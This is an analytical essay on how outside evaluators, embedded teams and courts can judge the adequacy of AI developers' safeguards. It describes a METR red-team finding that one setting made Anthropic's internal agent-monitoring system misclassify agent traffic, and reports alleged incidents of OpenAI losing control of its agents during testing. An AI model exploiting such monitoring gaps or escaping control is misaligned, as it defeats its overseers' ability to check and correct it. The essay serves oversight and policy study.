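METR had much deeper access in November and disagreed with Anthropic on a different point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. This matters because a developer that puts a model in the wrong tier will apply the wrong safeguards, even if it follows that tier's requirements faithfully.

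### Evaluators inside the company

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. METR found that changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which made it much less likely that anyone would check that traffic. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to people without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The flaw resembles the software flag behind the contractor gap, and a tester with an ordinary account would have had little chance of finding either.

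*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), argues from cases like this that evaluators should work inside developers, with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Evaluators on site can ask follow-up questions and compare what a company tells them with what they see. They can also examine sensitive systems without the developer exposing those systems to the internet.

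Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Serious concerns the developer left unresolved would go to its board or a similar body, and in some cases to a government.

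Developers have begun to do this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to host embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman later made a similar commitment. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei now proposes embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation.

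The arrangement at OpenAI has so far been much more limited. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days there investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to rely for much of the analysis on AI agents that were often unreliable.

For its November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had deeper access and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that they are relying on METR's judgement, but most of them can't check it.

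Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to this reliance on private judgement. She values outside evaluators but worries that it is too early to talk of "auditing", because companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She is mainly concerned with loss of control over AI, for which there are no settled methods of measurement. She is right that an auditor can do little with a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize". The same problem will arise under Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks. But the objection has less force for misuse safeguards. SecureBio could measure a refusal rate, report a failure and measure again, and lacked only a pass mark.

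A harsher objection is that embedded evaluators aren't independent. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that they are too close socially to the people they assess, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has publicly criticised Anthropic's Risk Report, which is some evidence of independence, but that criticism didn't stop a release. An evaluator's independence will be tested more severely when its findings would cost the company months of revenue.

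A law that gave evaluators a right of access would protect them from losing it, but would not address friendships or a shortage of staff. Using several organisations would help with both, and would make it harder for a company to quietly replace an evaluator it disliked.

Embedded teams are also limited in what they cover. Charnock and colleagues recommend that these teams begin with how developers monitor their internal agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether the models are aligned. These topics bear directly on unauthorised actions by a model, but not on how long an outsider needs to jailbreak the public product. A developer could host an excellent embedded team and still have no one test its claim about misuse.

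### Judgement after the event

A court can also judge whether safeguards were adequate after something has gone wrong. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and so became a public nuisance under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. He considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

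OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that since the attack it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The first point could work against OpenAI, because if every lab knew of the problem, it is easier to argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack.

The case won't decide whether Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, because the attack happened during an internal test of other models with the production safeguards off. But it could produce a standard of adequacy that no developer wrote, and bring out evidence that voluntary reviews haven't. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

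Lawsuits may make developers less open with evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that courts can force companies to disclose audit findings. For example, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. If hosting evaluators is voluntary, a company that does so risks creating evidence against itself, a risk that a more secretive rival avoids.

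### What would count as a refutation

The lack of known catastrophic attacks using a developer's model is weak evidence that its safeguards are adequate, because such attacks would be rare even with poor safeguards. Suppose adequate safeguards would allow one attack every 20 years on average and inadequate ones would allow one every five. The chance of a year without an attack is then about 95% with adequate safeguards and 82% with inadequate ones. Someone who was 50% confident that the safeguards were adequate should be only about 54% confident after a year without an attack.

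A longer record would be more informative, but developers change or replace models too quickly to build one. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months. A biological attack could take longer than that to prepare, so the harm from a model might appear only after its successor had replaced it. A record of "no known attacks" would also miss any attack that nobody noticed. During the contractor gap, the faulty flag also switched off the logging of suspicious requests.

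A single attack wouldn't settle the question either. In the same example, a year with at least one attack should raise confidence that the safeguards are inadequate from 50% to about 79%. A developer that accepts some residual risk accepts that an attack may happen even if its claim is true.

If a developer states the assumptions behind its safety case, outsiders can refute the case without waiting for an attack. Clymer and colleagues divide their safety case into smaller claims for this reason. One claim is that the safeguards red-teamers attack are no stronger than the ones customers will encounter. Another is that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, which is doubtful if the model recognises tests. A third is that the safeguards stay in place, which the contractor gap would have refuted even though Anthropic found no misuse.

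The table applies the same approach to three readings of "match". The last column covers what Anthropic and OpenAI published about Fable 5, Astra and their successors.

| Reading | Evidence that would support the claim | Result that would refute it | Has either developer published the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Trials showing how much time the model saves, and red-teaming showing that evasion takes at least as long for the same task and kind of attacker | An attacker of that kind gets the help, by any route, in less time than it saves | No. Anthropic has published estimates of time saved and of red-team effort, but for different tasks |
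| Equivalence | Skilled testers who try to evade the safeguards get no more from the new model than from the weaker one, within a margin fixed beforehand | A repeatable jailbreak gets the new model to complete harmful tasks that the weaker one can't | In part. Anthropic's automated attacker completed fewer tasks on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8, and OpenAI compared Astra with Sol on open requests, but neither published a margin beforehand |
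| Residual risk | An estimate covering all attackers and routes, with even its upper range below a limit fixed beforehand | A better estimate exceeds the limit, or attacks happen much more often than the estimate allows | No. Both have published judgements that the risk is acceptable, but no numerical limit |
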